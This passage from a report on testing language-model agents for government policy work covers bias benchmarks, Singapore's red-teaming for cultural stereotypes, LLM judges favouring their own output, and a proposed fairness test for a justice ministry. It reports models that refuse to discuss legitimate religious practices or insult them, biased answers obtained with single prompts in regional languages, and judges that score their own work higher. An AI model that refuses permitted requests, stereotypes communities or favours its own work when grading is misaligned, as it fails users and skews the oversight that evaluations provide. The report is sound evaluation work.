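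The city publishes the results as simple ratings because many of the 18 staff members the researchers had interviewed, from data scientists to policymakers, found ordinary benchmark scores hard to interpret. Some said raw scores would tempt them to choose the top model without considering anything else. Samson and colleagues recommend using the ratings only to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on the actual task.

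Neither benchmark covers agents or includes a Claude or Gemini model, although British officials could choose models from either family in Redbox. A ministry could reuse the methods, but it would need newer results.

### Asking local people to look for bias

A fixed benchmark covers only the problems its designers thought of. In red-teaming, people instead try to make a model produce something harmful. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used this method in late 2024 to look for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as culture and language took part from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia and Japan. More than 300 people also joined online.

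Before the exercise, participants helped identify the three most important bias concerns in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting local people on what counts as harmful, so that the threshold fits their society. This avoids judging all nine countries by one country's idea of what is offensive, though a majority's representatives could still choose concerns that matter little to a minority.

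The four models included Claude 3.5 and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model. Campaign Asia, a marketing magazine, reports that 86.1% of the biased answers followed a single prompt, so an ordinary user could have received them without trying to trick the model. Nearly 70% of the biased answers were in regional languages. This could be because participants made most of their attempts in those languages, but the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) also concludes that safeguards were weaker in them than in English.

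*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark based on Southeast Asian cultures, also found that models struggled with culturally subtle risks and often failed to distinguish sensitive content from clearly safe or harmful content. A ministry's agent could therefore refuse to discuss a legitimate religious practice, or insult it.

Both projects mostly test what a model writes, so a brief on marriage that contains no stereotypes could pass even if it never mentions Roma couples. The justice ministry could adapt the Singaporean method by asking people from each community to find an important option that the agent leaves out.

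### When models mark the answers

Because expert judges are expensive, many researchers have a language model do the scoring, but the model may favour its own work. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, report signs of this in a test close to policy advice. They had GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and a small Llama model write recommendations from evidence in British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. Each model then rated how well all the recommendations matched those in the original reports. Edwards and colleagues concluded that the GPT and Cohere judges scored their own output higher.

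Their detailed figures are less clear. When the prompt contained no example, all three judges gave GPT-4o's recommendations the highest average score. When it contained one example, all three scored Command R+'s highest. The Cohere judge therefore favoured its own recommendations only when the other two judges did too, which suggests that those recommendations were better. Dalerci and colleagues checked three other judges on 200 samples for each measure and found no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality. They acknowledge that earlier studies did find it, so a ministry should still avoid using the same model as author and judge.

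Disagreement between judges is a more certain problem. In the German tests, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the point explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. Most of the measures fell below the usual standard for reliable scoring. Human judges often disagree about as much on such tasks, but a ministry can ask them for their reasons.

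Edwards and colleagues also had subject experts rate GPT-4o's recommendations. The experts considered about 60% of them practical enough to act on. No automatic score, whether from a language model or a simpler text comparison, correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings. Replacing the experts with automatic scoring would therefore have changed the results considerably, even though the reports were in English and came from two countries that models have learned a lot about.

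A judge may also share the author's gaps in knowledge, even if the two models come from different companies. If neither model associates Roma couples with unregistered marriage, the judge will not deduct marks when the author leaves those couples out.

### Checking the document in front of the official

A good test result is also weak evidence that a model will handle the next document well. Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, two Harvard computer scientists, make this argument in *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. Officials can ask a model to summarise almost anything, so nobody can test every kind of document in advance. The quality of a summary also depends on its purpose. A record of what a meeting decided may suit the person carrying out the decision but not a minister who needs to know who objected. They conclude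 that a failed test is a reason for concern but do not think a pass justifies confidence.

They propose that software should help officials check each result as they use it, much as a spelling checker underlines a doubtful word and leaves the decision to the writer. When the result is a summary, the software can identify what is missing because the official has supplied the full text. It could group the unused passages and display them. Suppose a summary of the marriage consultation leaves out 200 passages. If 140 are greetings, 45 concern fees and 15 describe Roma couples whom landlords refused joint tenancies, an official could spot the third group in a minute.

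A simpler method is to have the model summarise what it left out, but Doshi-Velez and Glassman warn that the model may be confidently wrong about that too. They also doubt that software can reliably tell which community a writer belongs to, since members of a community do not all write alike. People from different backgrounds would still have to check whether some groups' views were missing.

There is no complete list to compare an agent's proposed options with, but the software can group them by cost or by the people they help. If every option for religious marriages applies only to future weddings, the grouping might prompt an official to ask about couples who are already married. This is a sensible way to catch omissions, which ordinary review tends to miss, but the article proposes it without reporting a trial. It also wouldn't help with evidence the agent never found.

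### A test for the justice ministry

The justice ministry could combine these methods in its own test. It would start with pairs of scenarios that describe the same policy problem for two groups. In one version, couples from the majority marry in church and never register. In the other, the same number of Roma couples marry in a family ceremony, with the same incomes and the same losses when they separate. Officials and people from both communities would write the scenarios together to make the details realistic.

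Each scenario would offer four policies. Family lawyers and members of the affected community would rank them without seeing the agent's ranking or each other's, and add any option they thought was missing. The panel should include people who are likely to disagree, such as a separated wife and a community elder. The agent should agree with the panel about as often on Roma couples as on majority couples, though its choices for the two groups may differ because their circumstances may call for different policies. The ministry should also record how often panel members agree with each other, since nobody can expect an agent to match a divided panel.

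Rankings of ready-made options cannot show what an agent would leave out of its own brief. For some scenarios, the panel should read three briefs: one by the agent, one by an official working alone, and one by an official using the agent. Panel members would rank the briefs without knowing who or what wrote each one, and mark any missing group or option. The comparison with unaided officials is essential because they also overlook groups of people. Saving the agent's searches would show whether it failed to find relevant evidence or found it and left it out.

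The ministry could then run swap tests, changing only the couples' faith, the organisation behind a submission or the language of the request. It should also rerun the original prompt unchanged. If the recommendation changes in 15% of the unchanged reruns and 17% of those with a different faith, there is little sign that faith matters. If the second figure is 45%, the panel should look at the reasons.

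The number of scenarios determines what the ministry can learn. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's rates of agreement with the panel for the two groups, and p̄ their average. The number of scenarios needed for each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would wrongly find a difference one time in 20 if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For agreement of 60% and 20%, the numerator is (1.36 + 0.53)², or about 3.57. Dividing by 0.4² gives 22.3, so the ministry needs 23 scenarios per group. The last column assumes that a reader spends 20 minutes on each scenario.

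| Agreement, majority | Agreement, minority | Scenarios per group | Hours to read both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 23 | 15 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 | 65 |
| 50% | 40% | about 390 | 260 |

A ministry can feasibly test for a very large gap, but few could ask volunteers from a small community to read for 260 hours. Matching the scenarios helps somewhat, because the ministry can compare the two versions of each directly. If the agent agreed with the panel on one version but not the other in only 30% of pairs, about 235 pairs would be enough to detect the difference between 50% and 40%. Several ministries could also share the work if their communities and laws were similar. Each additional minority would need its own scenarios.

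A small test can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose the agent agrees with the panel on 13 of 23 majority scenarios and 10 of 23 Roma ones. The gap of 13 percentage points is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points in favour of the Roma scenarios to 42 points against them, so the test cannot rule out a very large bias.

The ministry should therefore set its rule for withholding the agent before it sees any results, and should not treat the lack of a significant difference as a pass. It could keep the agent out of family law if any of these things happened:

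- Briefs prepared with the agent left out an essential group or option more often than briefs by officials alone.
- Changing only the faith or the source changed the recommendation more often than a plain rerun did, and the panel could see no good reason.
- The agent agreed with the panel significantly less often on a minority's scenarios than on the majority's.

If none of them happened, officials could use the agent to search and draft, as long as each document was checked, but not to choose the recommendation. The ministry would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer changed the model. This strict rule might sometimes keep a useful tool from officials. That seems acceptable for a marriage law, since they can still write the brief as they did before.

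### Whether testing has made a difference

No published study appears to show that tests of this kind changed which model a government bought or reduced harm. Dalerci and colleagues, who work with German public bodies, observe that systematic evaluation rarely informs the choice of model, while media coverage and a preference for domestic companies often do. In Amsterdam, procurement limited which models the researchers tested. They left out models whose data terms did not meet the city's requirements and models that its approved cloud provider did not yet offer. Samson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a low bias score in a benchmark leads to fairer treatment in practice.

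Singapore's exercise had more visible results. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that it supplied data for new benchmarks and identified problems that the government is now pursuing. Several of these researchers helped to organise the exercise, and the paper does not report that any model became less biased. The next edition could have repeated the cultural tests on newer models, but its focus, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), was whether applications leak data.

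A government could find out with little effort whether test results affect which model it buys. It could ask buyers to write down which model they would choose and why, before and after they see the results. Measuring harm would take longer. A ministry could introduce the test in some policy teams a year before the others, and have people from the affected communities count the omissions in briefs from both groups.
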